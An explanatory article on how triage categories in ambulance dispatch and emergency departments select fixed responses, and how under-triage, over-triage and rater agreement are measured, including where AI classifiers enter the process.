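# Errors in AI classification that selects fixed response protocols

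## How a category selects a fixed response

Triage means sorting cases by urgency when a service cannot attend to all of them at once. Ambulance dispatchers sort callers, and emergency department nurses sort arriving patients. They assign each case a category, a short label such as "level 2" or "10-C-3". In many services, staff or software then look up the category in a response table, a fixed list with one response for each category, and carry out that response. Security teams do much the same when their software labels an alert and runs the playbook, a set sequence of steps, for that label.

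Information about the case leads to a category, the response table turns the category into a response, and the response affects the outcome. This process is quick, and it lets doctors and managers settle hard choices in advance instead of leaving them to whoever is on shift. But once a case has a category, nobody needs to judge the case itself again before the response begins, so a wrong category can bring a response meant for somebody else. AI systems have begun to do some of the sorting. Medicine has studied sorting errors by people and scripts for decades, and its methods apply to AI systems too.

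### An emergency call

Ambulance services in many English-speaking countries use a script for medical emergency calls called the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS). Suppose a woman calls because her 58-year-old husband has chest pain. The dispatcher reads out the opening questions, including "Okay, tell me exactly what happened", and uses the answer to choose one of about thirty numbered protocols, each for one kind of complaint. Chest pain is protocol 10. The dispatcher then asks, still from the script, whether he is fully alert, whether he is breathing normally, and whether he is clammy or changing colour.

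The answers produce a determinant code with three parts: the protocol number, a letter for the level, and a number for the particular finding within that level. *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025), a journal letter by the system's stewards, uses chest pain as an example. A patient of 35 or older who has chest pain, breathes normally and has no other symptom gets the code 10-C-3. If he is also clammy, or not alert, or has had a heart attack before, he gets one of the 10-D codes. The level can therefore depend on whether a frightened relative thinks his skin feels damp. The generic response to 10-C-3 is one ambulance, driving without lights and sirens, with an advanced life support crew that can make a full cardiac assessment. For the 10-D codes, the accepted practice is to send the same kind of crew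 at once, with lights and sirens.

In the most extreme cases, dispatchers skip most of the questioning and can assign an E code during the opening questions. Any trained crew nearby may then go, including police or fire crews who would never attend an ordinary medical call. The IAED Journal, the magazine of the academy that maintains the system, gives the example of an angler in Bournemouth who choked on a Dover sole he was holding over his mouth as a joke. The first clinician reached him in under two minutes, and he survived.

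The letters run from A (ALPHA) to E (ECHO), with an extra level, OMEGA, for cases that may need only a referral. The levels combine how fast help must travel with how skilled it must be. Clawson and Dernocoeur (2001), in *Determinant Codes Versus Response*, excerpts from the system's textbook, insist that the levels are not a scale of severity, though they look like one. In the textbook's sample configuration, a C call gets an advanced crew that usually drives without sirens, while a B call gets a basic crew that usually drives with them. Moving a patient from C to B there usually means that a less skilled crew is sent but travels faster.

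The academy defines the codes and forbids local changes to them, but each ambulance agency decides which response each code receives and may give two codes at the same level different responses. The version that Clawson and Dernocoeur describe has 296 codes, and version 13.0 has 1,828, according to Braunschweiger in *Determinant Codes*. *Quo vadis joint emergency dispatch system?* reports that Berlin's dispatch centre links 2,139 codes to its own dispatch order. Clawson and Dernocoeur estimate that the average agency has only about three responses.

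Local tables differ a good deal as a result. ICEMA's *Medical Priority Dispatch Minimum Response Assignments for Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Categories* (2025), in force in California's Inland Counties since November 2025, assigns an advanced crew to all nine of its chest-pain codes, even the one for a patient under 35 who is breathing normally. For abdominal pain, it assigns a basic crew to the A code and an advanced crew to the rest. Quebec translates the codes into its own priority levels, which *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated against paramedics' findings. Denmark has no separate table. According to *Paediatric medical emergency calls to a Danish Emergency Medical Dispatch Centre*, each of the five levels in the Danish index has its response built in, and A is the most urgent letter, whereas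 in Medical Priority Dispatch it is nearly the least urgent.

Braunschweiger describes the MPDS software as a "resource calculator" that determines the appropriate resources from the answers the dispatcher selects. Much of the process of choosing a response was therefore mechanical before AI was introduced. The dispatcher still had to turn the caller's account into answers and notice when the result looked wrong. The textbook allows the dispatcher to send more help than the software recommends, but to send less only if the patient's symptoms or situation have improved.

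The last link, from response to outcome, is weaker than the earlier ones. Clawson and Dernocoeur reproduce figures from a fire district in Tualatin, which sent every crew with lights and sirens until it adopted priority dispatch in 1985. Afterwards, 38% of responses used lights and sirens, and the average response time rose by 27 seconds, from 4:31 to 4:58. A delay of 27 seconds makes no difference to most patients but might matter to someone in cardiac arrest, and we cannot tell whether it does from an average over all calls.

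### A patient at the hospital door

Suppose the same man walks into an American emergency department instead. A nurse will probably sort him with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels of urgency, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) estimates that over 70% of US emergency departments use the ESI. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts the figure at 94%.

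The nurse works through up to four decision points, in order:

- **A.** Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? Chest pain with a systolic blood pressure of 80 and signs of poor circulation would mean level 1.
- **B.** Is the situation high-risk? Active chest pain that suggests a heart attack, in a patient who is stable for now, means level 2. The man's sorting ends here.
- **C.** How many types of resource will the patient need before doctors can decide where he goes next? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Two blood tests count once; a blood test and an X-ray count twice.
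- **D.** Are the vital signs worrying? In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider, and perhaps raise the patient to level 2.

The handbook illustrates the last step with a 28-year-old woman who has abdominal pain and whose last period was eight weeks ago. She would be a level 3, but her pulse of 120 and blood pressure of 92/50 could mean internal bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, so she becomes a level 2.

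An ESI level mainly sets a patient's place in the queue. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales set a maximum wait for each level. The ESI does not, and according to its handbook, some level-2 patients will wait for a bed when the department is crowded. Some departments also use the level to send patients to a separate treatment area. The levels order patients only coarsely. Sax and colleagues examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals and found 61% at level 3 and under 1% at each of levels 1 and 5.

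A dispatch code determines more than an ESI level does. It selects a vehicle, a crew and the use of sirens, and the ambulance is on the road before anyone trained has seen the patient. Scott and colleagues compare the dispatch centre to the entrance of an emergency room, with the dispatcher as its triage nurse. Both look for risk rather than make a diagnosis, but the nurse can take a pulse, can raise the level if the patient gets worse in the waiting room, and hands over to a doctor who will choose the treatment whatever the level was. An ESI error delays care, which can be fatal, but it seldom determines the treatment. *Nine golden codes*, a study of air ambulance dispatch in the East of England, reports that dispatch staff can also change a code by hand as information comes in. But if a basic crew arrives and finds a heart attack, it has to call for an advanced crew, and the patient has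 to wait again.

### Counting the errors

Under-triage means giving a case a less urgent category than it needs, and over-triage means giving it a more urgent one. Counting either requires a reference standard, which is whatever people use to decide the correct category. A confusion matrix is a table of these counts by assigned category and correct category.

Geneva's dispatch centre supplies a good example. Larribau, Chappuis and colleagues (2020), in *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre*, took 148,979 assessments by nurses and paramedics who answer emergency calls there, using the city's own system and not the MPDS. They compared the decision to use lights and sirens with the severity score that the ambulance crew or emergency physician gave the patient at the scene. About 21% of patients turned out to be severe. Scaled to 1,000 calls and rounded, the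 results look like this:

| | Severe at the scene | Not severe at the scene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lights and sirens** | 184 | 416 (over-triage) | 600 |
| **No lights and sirens** | 26 (under-triage) | 374 | 400 |
| **Total** | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the service classed as urgent: 184 of 210, or 87.5% in the unrounded data. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it classed as non-urgent: 374 of 790, or 47.3%. Both are calculated from the columns of the table, while the predictive values are calculated from the rows. Positive predictive value is the share of "urgent" labels that were right, 184 of 600, or about 31%. Negative predictive value is the share of "not urgent" labels that were right, about 93%.

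Published under-triage and over-triage rates are of little use without their denominators, because researchers divide by different totals. The 26 missed patients are 12.5% of all severe patients but only 6.6% of the calls that went without sirens. Larribau and colleagues report the smaller figure as their under-triage rate. The over-triage rate is likewise 53% or 69%, depending on whether the 416 unnecessary siren runs are divided by all non-severe patients or all siren runs. Either denominator is valid, depending on the purpose. A patient with a heart attack would want to know the 12.5%, because it is the share of severe patients who are missed. The 6.6% is the share of "no sirens" labels that are wrong, which a manager needs to know when deciding whether to trust the label.

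Predictive values also depend on prevalence, the share of cases that are truly urgent:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

One of the studies that Larribau and colleagues use for comparison had a prevalence of 3.3%. At that prevalence, Geneva's sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 5%, down from 31%. About 95% of siren runs would then count as over-triage, even though sensitivity and specificity would be unchanged. Two services, or one AI system in two cities, cannot be ranked on these rates unless the prevalence is similar.

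Overall accuracy, the share of all calls classified correctly, is an even worse guide. Geneva's is 56%. A service that never used sirens would score 79% on the same calls but would miss every severe patient.

### Where an AI enters the chain

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), however, Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023 without having addressed a 2019 memo that warned of bias linked to accents, disabilities and race. If the memo was right, a single confusion matrix for the whole city could show good overall results while sensitivity was poor for some groups of callers.

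The effect of an error depends on which of three roles the AI has in the chain. As an **adviser**, it gives a prompt to a human classifier, who assigns the category. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a cardiac-arrest detector in Copenhagen that was designed for this role. One model transcribed the call, another predicted from the text whether the patient was in cardiac arrest, and the dispatcher received the prediction without an explanation. As a **classifier with human review**, the AI assigns the category, and a person confirms or overrides it before the response goes out. In the chest-pain call, the system would propose 10-C-3 and the dispatcher would have a few seconds to object. As a **direct classifier**, the AI assigns the category and the response follows without human review.

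In New Orleans, AI comes close to the direct role, but only in a narrow task. It screens some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no human call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) describes short-staffed centres that let AI handle non-emergency calls. Even on these calls, the AI has to recognise emergencies, because some people who ring about a minor matter are describing one.

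Little research has tested how well any of this works. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven concerned recognising the patient's condition, which is the category link of the chain, and five concerned dispatch decisions such as priority and routing. Most of the evidence came from studies that built models and tested them on past records. None of these studies tested its model on independent data from elsewhere or checked whether the model's stated probabilities matched how often it was right. The two randomised trials showed no consistent improvement in dispatch. Overall, the evidence gives weak support for the adviser role and even less for the direct one.

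A service that installs such a system has to work out how to measure its category errors, how to limit the harm they do, and when to pass a case to a person before the response is final (escalation). Measurement has to come first because the other two depend on its results. It is harder than the Geneva table suggests, because the table's columns are based on a score that crews gave at the scene. A different definition of "severe" would have moved patients from one column to the other and changed every rate, even though the calls themselves were the same.

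## What counts as a wrong category

The same code can count as correct, over-triage or under-triage, depending on the evidence used to judge it. Suppose the dispatcher gives the 58-year-old man with chest pain the code 10-C-3, which brings an advanced crew without sirens. Senior dispatchers who later listen to the recording agree that his wife's answers lead to that code, so they count it as correct. The crew finds him comfortable and free of pain, and would call it over-triage. At the hospital, a blood test shows a heart attack and doctors open a blocked artery within the hour, so they would call it under-triage.

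Researchers have used all three answers as reference standards: expert opinion on the information the classifier had, the patient's condition when help arrives, and the care the patient later receives. Even small changes within one standard can alter the measured error rates. Lossius, Rehn and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating trauma triage precision*, checked whether a trauma team had met each patient with "major trauma" among 1,384 injured patients at a Norwegian hospital. They applied eight definitions of that term to the same patients and the same team responses. When it meant a high injury score, 585 patients qualified, under-triage was 28.4% and over-triage was 61.5%. When it meant death within 30 days or a penetrating injury to the head, neck, trunk, upper arm or thigh, 132 patients qualified, under-triage fell to 12.9% and over-triage rose to 89.4%.

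### Expert opinion on the same information

Experts can judge a classification by reviewing the information the classifier had, whether a written case, a recorded call or a patient at the triage desk, and choosing a category themselves. This is fair to the dispatcher or AI because it doesn't blame them for facts that emerged later. It is also common. Sax and colleagues cite a review in which over 75% of studies of triage accuracy relied on experts who read medical records or simulated cases.

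*Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems* (2022), a systematic review, reports that all the studies of AI triage software it covered used the judgement of selected clinicians as the standard. Software tested this way can at best match the clinicians. If it detects a danger that they overlooked, the evaluation counts that as an error. Clinicians also disagree about the same case. Researchers usually measure their agreement with kappa, a score corrected for chance. Test cases often leave out patients whose illness nobody could have predicted. The review does not identify a clearly better standard.

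One improvement is to have experts watch triage as it happens. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* (2026) describes a protocol in which experts with at least five years of triage experience will practise on shared scenarios, then watch routine triage in seven centres. They will record the level they think correct and the reason for any mismatch. An expert in the room can see that a patient is grey or short of breath, which a written case may not mention.

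Disagreement with a clinician does not always mean that a category was wrong. Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the level that a nurse in Brazil assigned on arrival with the level that a physician assigned at the end of the visit. The physician had information from the visit that the nurse lacked, so some of the mismatches reflect hindsight.

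### The care the patient later receives

Sax and colleagues used hospital records in place of a panel. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses first agreed on a list of critical interventions. The most serious were lifesaving steps within an hour of arrival, such as a breathing tube or admission to intensive care. Certain critical drugs, and the lifesaving steps if they came after the first hour, formed the next grade. The researchers then applied fixed rules to every visit:

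- A patient at ESI level 3 counts as under-triaged if any intervention from either grade followed.
- A patient at level 2 counts as under-triaged if a lifesaving step followed within the hour.
- A patient at level 2 or 3 counts as over-triaged if he or she used fewer than two types of resource.

The rules for the other levels work similarly. When clinicians reviewed 200 random records without seeing the algorithm's result, they reached the same result 96% of the time.

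Under the rules, 3.3% of the 5.3 million visits counted as under-triage and 28.9% as over-triage. Nurses put only 65.9% of the patients who needed a critical intervention at level 1 or 2. The under-triage rate can still be as low as 3.3% because it is a share of all visits, and the published results imply that only about 3% of visits involved a critical intervention.

Some misses were more serious than others. Of the patients who needed a lifesaving step within the hour, 60.9% had too low a level, but most of these were at level 2, one level too low. The remaining 14.1% were at level 3 or lower. Sax and colleagues mention patients at level 4 who turned out to need clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. They judge about a third of all under-triage to be "meaningful". One frequent pattern looks fixable. Nearly 12,000 patients at level 3 needed concentrated glucose, usually a treatment for low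 blood sugar, and more than half of them were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug, which a nurse or an AI could have looked up.

This standard can be applied to many patients, but it partly measures how doctors practise. Sax and colleagues cite evidence that emergency physicians differ twofold in how many tests and admissions they order. The same level 3 patient may therefore count as correctly triaged or over-triaged depending on how cautious the doctor is. A level 2 patient with a sudden, severe headache counts as over-triaged if a scan is clear and nothing else follows, even though a nurse could not reliably have ruled out a brain haemorrhage without the scan. The assigned level can also influence care. If a high level leads doctors to order more tests, those tests make the level look right, and a patient who gets a low level and goes home untreated may never be counted as a miss.

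The same weakness affects comparisons between groups. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients, and a 4.6% higher risk of over-triage. These estimates are reliable only if treatment matched need equally well in both groups. If doctors failed to treat some seriously ill Black patients, the rules counted those patients as correctly triaged, and the real gap in under-triage is wider.

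Other researchers use simpler outcomes. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients, most of which treated levels 1 and 2 as "urgent". They note that no generally accepted reference standard for urgency exists, and use death soon after triage and admission to intensive care as substitutes:

| Reference standard | Pooled sensitivity (95% interval) | Pooled specificity (95% interval) |
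|---|---|---|
| Death soon after triage | 81.8% (71.8–88.9) | 70.5% (60.5–78.8) |
| Admission to intensive care | 81.5% (65.2–91.2) | 81.7% (71.9–88.6) |

Sensitivity for death varied widely between individual studies, from 46% to 100%. The outcomes are also crude measures of urgency. A patient whom a quick injection saves from a fatal allergic reaction counts as non-urgent if he goes home that evening, and a patient who dies of advanced cancer counts as urgent even if faster treatment could not have helped. Sax and colleagues counted many treatments, including glucose, that are seldom followed by intensive care or death, and most of the pooled studies came from single academic hospitals. The difference between the 82% here and the 66% in California therefore does not show that Californian nurses are worse at triage.

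### The patient's condition on arrival

Studies of dispatch often rely on what the ambulance crew finds. Dami, Golay and colleagues (2015) explain in *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* that a hospital doctor sees the patient later, when the crew may already have treated the problem. The crew is the first to see the patient in person, so its findings are the closest available check on what the dispatcher heard.

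The check is still imperfect. In the Swiss canton of Vaud, where Dami and colleagues studied 27,886 missions, crews score a patient's worst condition during the mission. Someone who collapses in the ambulance therefore counts as under-triaged even if he was well during the call. The under-triage count also included 36 severe cases in which an on-call doctor had specifically not asked for sirens. Most were in palliative care, where this can be a deliberate choice about how a patient should die rather than a sorting mistake. The study also attributed 247 "unnecessary" siren runs to dispatchers, although an on-call doctor at the scene had requested them.

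Services also disagree about which findings make a case urgent. In Vaud, about 22% of siren runs went to patients whom the crew scored as severe. *Association between ambulance dispatch priority and patient condition* (Ball, Williams and colleagues, 2016) classed only 5.8% of 111,485 top-priority dispatches in Perth as time-critical, based on the crew's transport decision. The two figures rest on different definitions and dispatch systems, so comparing them cannot establish which service sorts better. *The accuracy of medical dispatch* (Bohm and Kurland, 2018) reviewed 18 studies that were also too different to combine, and rated the overall evidence for dispatch accuracy as low or very low.

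### One set of counts, three sets of rates

Even when everyone accepts the reference standard, the denominator remains to be chosen. Nicoletta and colleagues compared 96,099 dispatches in the Quebec City region, from five months in each of 2021, 2022 and 2023, with the crews' decisions about transport. Of Quebec's five priorities, the researchers counted P0, P1 and P3 as urgent and P4 and P7 as non-urgent. They counted a patient as truly urgent if the crew found him or her unstable or potentially unstable. Their published counts add up as follows:

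| | Unstable or potentially unstable | Stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgent priority** | 18,405 | 57,484 | 75,889 |
| **Non-urgent priority** | 1,082 | 19,128 | 20,210 |
| **Total** | 19,487 | 76,612 | 96,099 |

Dividing the two kinds of error by three different totals gives three pairs of rates:

| Denominator | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 1.1% | 59.8% |
| Calls given that category | 5.4% | 75.7% |
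| Calls with that true need | 5.6% | 75.0% |

The paper's headline rates are 5.4% and 75.7%, which means they are calculated as shares of the calls given each category, but its methods table defines both rates by true need. This error barely changes the two figures, but only because the number of urgent labels happens to be close to the number of stable patients.

How the rates are calculated matters more when the paper compares Quebec's priorities with the standard MPDS levels, counting C, D and E as urgent. The published rates are similar, with under-triage at 5.4% for Quebec's priorities and 7.2% for the MPDS levels, and over-triage at 75.7% and 74.7%. When the rates are calculated by true need, using the published sensitivities and specificities, under-triage is 5.6% for Quebec and 10.0% for the MPDS levels, and over-triage is 75.0% and 67.4%. Quebec's priorities miss about 870 fewer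 unstable patients but send an urgent response to about 5,800 more stable ones, a trade-off that the published rates barely show.

Both versions start from the same codes and separate unstable from stable patients about equally well. The area under the curve, the usual summary of this, is 0.70 for both. It is the chance that a random unstable patient has a higher priority than a random stable one, with ties counted as half. The versions differ mostly in where they set the threshold.

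### The stewards' objection

The people who maintain the MPDS dispute that three-quarters of urgent dispatches were mistakes. In their reply, Scott and colleagues argue that dispatchers have to respond to risk, and that a call can rightly be urgent based on what was known at the time, even if the crew finds a stable patient. Scott and Clawson (2026), in *Does The MPDS Over-Triage?*, add that a dispatcher's finding is a "snapshot in time". A patient who was not alert during the call may be fully alert when the crew arrives.

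The term "over-triage" sounds like an accusation, and for a single call it often should not be one. But this objection to the term cannot settle whether a category is too urgent, because it would apply to any rate of over-triage, including 99.9%. Researchers can test whether patients in the higher categories are at higher risk, and by how much.

Quebec's priorities pass the first part of that test. Crews found 49% of P0 patients unstable or potentially unstable, 32.5% of P1, 14.1% of P3, 6.3% of P4 and 4.7% of P7. In *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out-of-Hospital Time Critical Interventions* (2024), Levy, Crowe and colleagues tested the MPDS letters themselves on 1.7 million incidents in eight American ambulance systems. The systems' medical directors or their delegates voted on which treatments and diagnoses counted as time-critical. The study had hospital outcomes for about 544,000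 of the patients taken to hospital.

| MPDS level | Time-critical treatment by the crew | Time-critical outcome in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| OMEGA | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| ALPHA | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| BRAVO | 3.7% | 11.7% |
| CHARLIE | 6.7% | 13.7% |
| DELTA | 10.2% | 14.0% |
| ECHO | 37.7% | 31.3% |

These results support the stewards' second complaint, that Nicoletta and colleagues grouped different levels together as "urgent". An ECHO patient was more than five times as likely as a CHARLIE patient to need time-critical treatment from the crew. The gap between CHARLIE and DELTA is much smaller, and there is almost none in hospital outcomes.

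Lumping does not explain most of the over-triage in Quebec. It is unclear whether P3 calls count as urgent, since crews may choose whether to use sirens for them. Even if we count all P3 calls as non-urgent, 66% of the remaining urgent dispatches went to stable patients. This change also raises the number of misses from 1,082 to 6,229, or 32% of all unstable patients.

The stewards' example, a patient of 35 or older with chest pain and no other symptom, also fits the Quebec data less well than it first seems. The province's criteria list chest pain in patients over 35 as a reason for prompt transport, so such a patient who is still in pain when the crew arrives should count as correctly classified as urgent. All 11,183 chest-pain calls in the study had an urgent priority, and crews classed 70% of the patients as stable. Some of the stable patients were presumably younger, some crews may not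 have followed the list, and some patients had presumably lost their pain before the crew arrived, which is the only group the "snapshot" argument covers.

Their third point is that Quebec should consider having more than five types of response for the hundreds of codes. For an 82-year-old who has fallen and may have broken a hip, the MPDS has separate codes for one to two hours on the floor and for more than two, because the danger to crushed muscle grows with time. A response table with few rows may lose that distinction. However, every ambulance in the region carries two basic life support paramedics, so Quebec City has no advanced crew to send to a 10-C-3 call. It can vary how quickly an ambulance comes, or have a nurse assess the caller by phone first, but adding rows to the table would not give it new kinds of ambulance.

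### Wrong category or wrong response

The dispute is partly about whether the error was in the classification or in the response table. A classifier makes an error when it puts a case in a category whose definition the case does not meet, for instance because a dispatcher or an AI mishears "he's breathing fine". A response table contains an error when the category is correct but the response listed for it does not suit the patients who belong there. Correcting the table changes the response for every case in the category, rather than for the single case affected by a classification error. Even if an AI chose the right code for every call in Quebec, any over-triage caused by the table would remain.

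When an ambulance uses its siren to reach a patient who is stable, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the call was given the wrong code or the table assigns the wrong response to that code. Someone has to check the recording to see whether the caller's answers justified the code, and expert opinion is most useful for this step. If the answers did justify it, and most patients with that code turn out to be stable, the table is more likely to be the problem.

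The Australian state of Victoria has revised its table on this basis. Andrew, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Aligning ambulance dispatch priority to patient acuity*, examined 11 months of records for each MPDS code, using an expert panel for some decisions. They found 105 codes that could move from lights and sirens (Code 1) to the next level down (Code 2), and 221 codes suitable for a second assessment by phone. They estimated that these changes would cut lights-and-sirens responses by 28% without changing the dispatchers' questions or codes, so much of Victoria's over-triage came from its table.

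The Parliament of Victoria's *Dispatch Grid Changes and Explanatory Notes* list the changes code by code, with a sample case for most of them. Some changes plainly correct the table. Several stroke codes for symptoms more than six hours old moved from Code 1 to Code 3 because no urgent treatment was available after that time. The category was accurate, but the faster response served no purpose while that remained true. Other changes are harder to interpret. The sample case for "Falls, not alert", which moved from Code 1 to Code 2, is a rolled ankle. Unless the patient was briefly dazed, somebody probably recorded the wrong answer about alertness. The reviewers found that the great majority of patients in this code were not critical, which may justify the change. But if that is because of wrong answers, slowing the response for the whole code also delays the ambulance for someone who has fallen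 and really is losing consciousness.

Tables that use only the letter of the code have a different weakness, because they ignore how risk varies between complaints with the same letter. Levy and colleagues examined which of 162 common combinations of complaint and letter could safely wait when ambulances were scarce. By their thresholds, 30 combinations were safe to hold and 72 were unsafe. The unsafe group included seven at ALPHA level and three at OMEGA. Some of these were transfers between facilities, where staff were already looking after the patient, but others were allergic reactions. Of the ALPHA allergy patients with hospital records, 36.6% had a time-critical outcome. Similarly, in Quebec, 19 of the 107 allergy calls with a non-urgent priority involved an unstable patient. By contrast, only 0.7% of nearly 20,000 CHARLIE calls for abdominal pain needed time-critical treatment from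 the crew.

This evidence supports the stewards' advice that agencies should consider each code individually. It counts against their other recommendation, in which Scott and Clawson advise using the six-level response matrix directly, because the matrix sets the response by the code's letter. The academy, not the local agency, decides which letter a mild-looking allergic reaction receives.

England had a similar problem after it moved its call types into new response categories. NHS England's *Ambulance Response* (2018) reported more calls than expected in Category 2. It recommended reviewing how call types are assigned to categories, partly because the country's two triage systems assigned them differently.

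Quebec's own revision of the table comes closest to an experiment on it. In June 2023, the province changed the priority of 126 codes, raising 102 and lowering 24. The changes affected 6,263 of the calls in that year's data, about 16%. Between 2022 and 2023, sensitivity rose from 94.4% to 95.5% and specificity fell from 25.6% to 22.6%. Measured by true need, under-triage therefore fell from 5.6% to 4.5% and over-triage rose from 74.4% to 77.4%, as we would expect from a revision that mostly raised priorities. But sensitivity had risen by the same 1.1 points the year before, when there was no revision, so the revision may not explain all of the 2023 increase. The paper's text gives larger changes, a 2.5% fall in under-triage and a 3.7% rise in over-triage, which its yearly figures do not support.

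Only about 622 of the affected calls moved up from non-urgent to urgent. Moving a call from P3 to P1 would have made a siren compulsory but would not have changed any of these rates.

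## Agreement between raters and what it leaves out

In many triage studies, researchers give the same cases to two or more people and count how often they pick the same category, which avoids the need to choose a reference standard. Agreement matters because a patient's place in the queue should not depend on which nurse is at the desk. But nurses can agree on the wrong category, and kappa, the usual measure of agreement, does not distinguish a missed emergency from a false alarm. Kappa has the same weakness when researchers use it to compare an AI system's choices with the correct categories.

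### Correcting for chance

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, especially when most cases belong in one category. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases that the raters put in the same category. Expected agreement is the share they would put in the same category if each rater assigned categories at random, but used each one as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when observed agreement equals expected agreement, and negative when observed agreement is lower.

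Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients are emergencies. A classifier that calls nobody an emergency is right 95% of the time, but its expected agreement with the truth is also 95%, so its kappa is 0. That is a real advantage over plain accuracy. Now take two more useful classifiers:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 32 |
| Observed agreement with the truth | 98.0% | 96.8% |
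| Expected agreement | 92.3% | 87.6% |
| Kappa | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Classifier A labels 3% of patients as emergencies, and 5% really are. By chance, its labels would match the patients' true status on "emergency" in 0.03 × 0.05 of cases and on "not an emergency" in 0.97 × 0.95, a total of 92.3%. The observed agreement is 98.0%, so kappa is (0.980 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923), or 0.74.

Classifier A leaves 20 emergencies in the ordinary queue, while classifier B leaves none there but rushes 32 people who could have waited. Most hospitals would prefer B, even though the two have the same kappa and A has higher accuracy. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that the worse classifier gets the higher kappa on some unbalanced sets of cases.

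### Partial credit for near misses

Most triage scales have five levels, and simple kappa treats a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 the same as one between levels 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, then applies the same formula to the credit. With linear weights on a five-level scale, raters one level apart get 75% credit and raters two levels apart get 50%. Quadratic weights reduce the credit in proportion to the square of the distance, so raters one level apart get 94% and raters two levels apart get 75%.

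The case for weighting is that the levels are ordered and larger errors are usually worse. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* argues for quadratic weights because moving a patient from red to yellow is less severe than moving the patient to green.

In a disputed Saudi study, *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, Alquraini, Awad and Hijazi (2015) asked five senior and five junior nurses in Riyadh to triage 160 written cases based on real visits. Agreement ranged from 52% at level 1 to 61% at level 3. Simple kappa between the senior and junior nurses was 0.63, and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.77.

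Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, replied that weighted kappa overstates reliability, since the nurses had agreed on only about half the cases. Weighted kappa barely penalizes one-level disagreements, and larger ones are rare when most patients are at levels 3 and 4. Mirhaghi added that nurses who expect most patients to be in the middle levels tend to choose those levels, which inflates agreement.

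Some of this criticism is mistaken. Kappa already partly allows for crowding in the middle, because expected agreement rises when both raters favour the same levels. Mirhaghi also quotes a kappa of 0.871, which the study reports as intra-rater agreement (a nurse's consistency with their own ratings), not agreement between nurses. Correcting for chance can only lower the agreement figure, so a simple kappa of 0.63 cannot come from raw agreement of 52–61%. The researchers must have calculated the two in different ways.

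However, the complaint about one-level disagreements is sound. *Evaluating implementation of the Emergency Severity Index in a Belgian hospital* compared nurses' answers to written cases with the official answers, and 77.5% were correct. The same answers gave a simple kappa of 0.72, a linear weighted kappa of 0.84 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.92.

Quadratic weighted kappa can be high even when a classifier misses every patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. In an invented example, 1,000 patients are divided equally among five levels, with those who need such an intervention at level 1. A classifier puts every level-1 patient at level 2 and classifies everyone else correctly. Its simple kappa is 0.75, its linear weighted kappa is 0.86, and its quadratic weighted kappa is 0.94.

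*IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), which tested language models on triage of primary care cases from Nigeria, found that the small model Llama 3.1 8B downgraded 77 of 100 emergencies one level, from "refer now" to "refer today". For bacterial meningitis or severe sepsis, a day's delay is likely to be fatal. The model had looked perfect in an earlier version of the benchmark, which counted any referral as safe.

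Researchers can choose weights that reflect how dangerous an error is instead of how many categories apart the ratings are. Van der Wulp and van Stel found that this lowers reported reliability in *Adjusting weigthed kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*, and in the Belgian data a triage-specific scheme lowered kappa from 0.92 to 0.79. *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* used weights that penalise disagreement most at the most urgent levels. These schemes are an improvement, but they require someone to decide how bad each error is. Linear and quadratic weights avoid that decision by treating under-triage and over-triage of the same size as equally bad. Those weights would not distinguish classifiers A and B, because with two categories every error is one category away.

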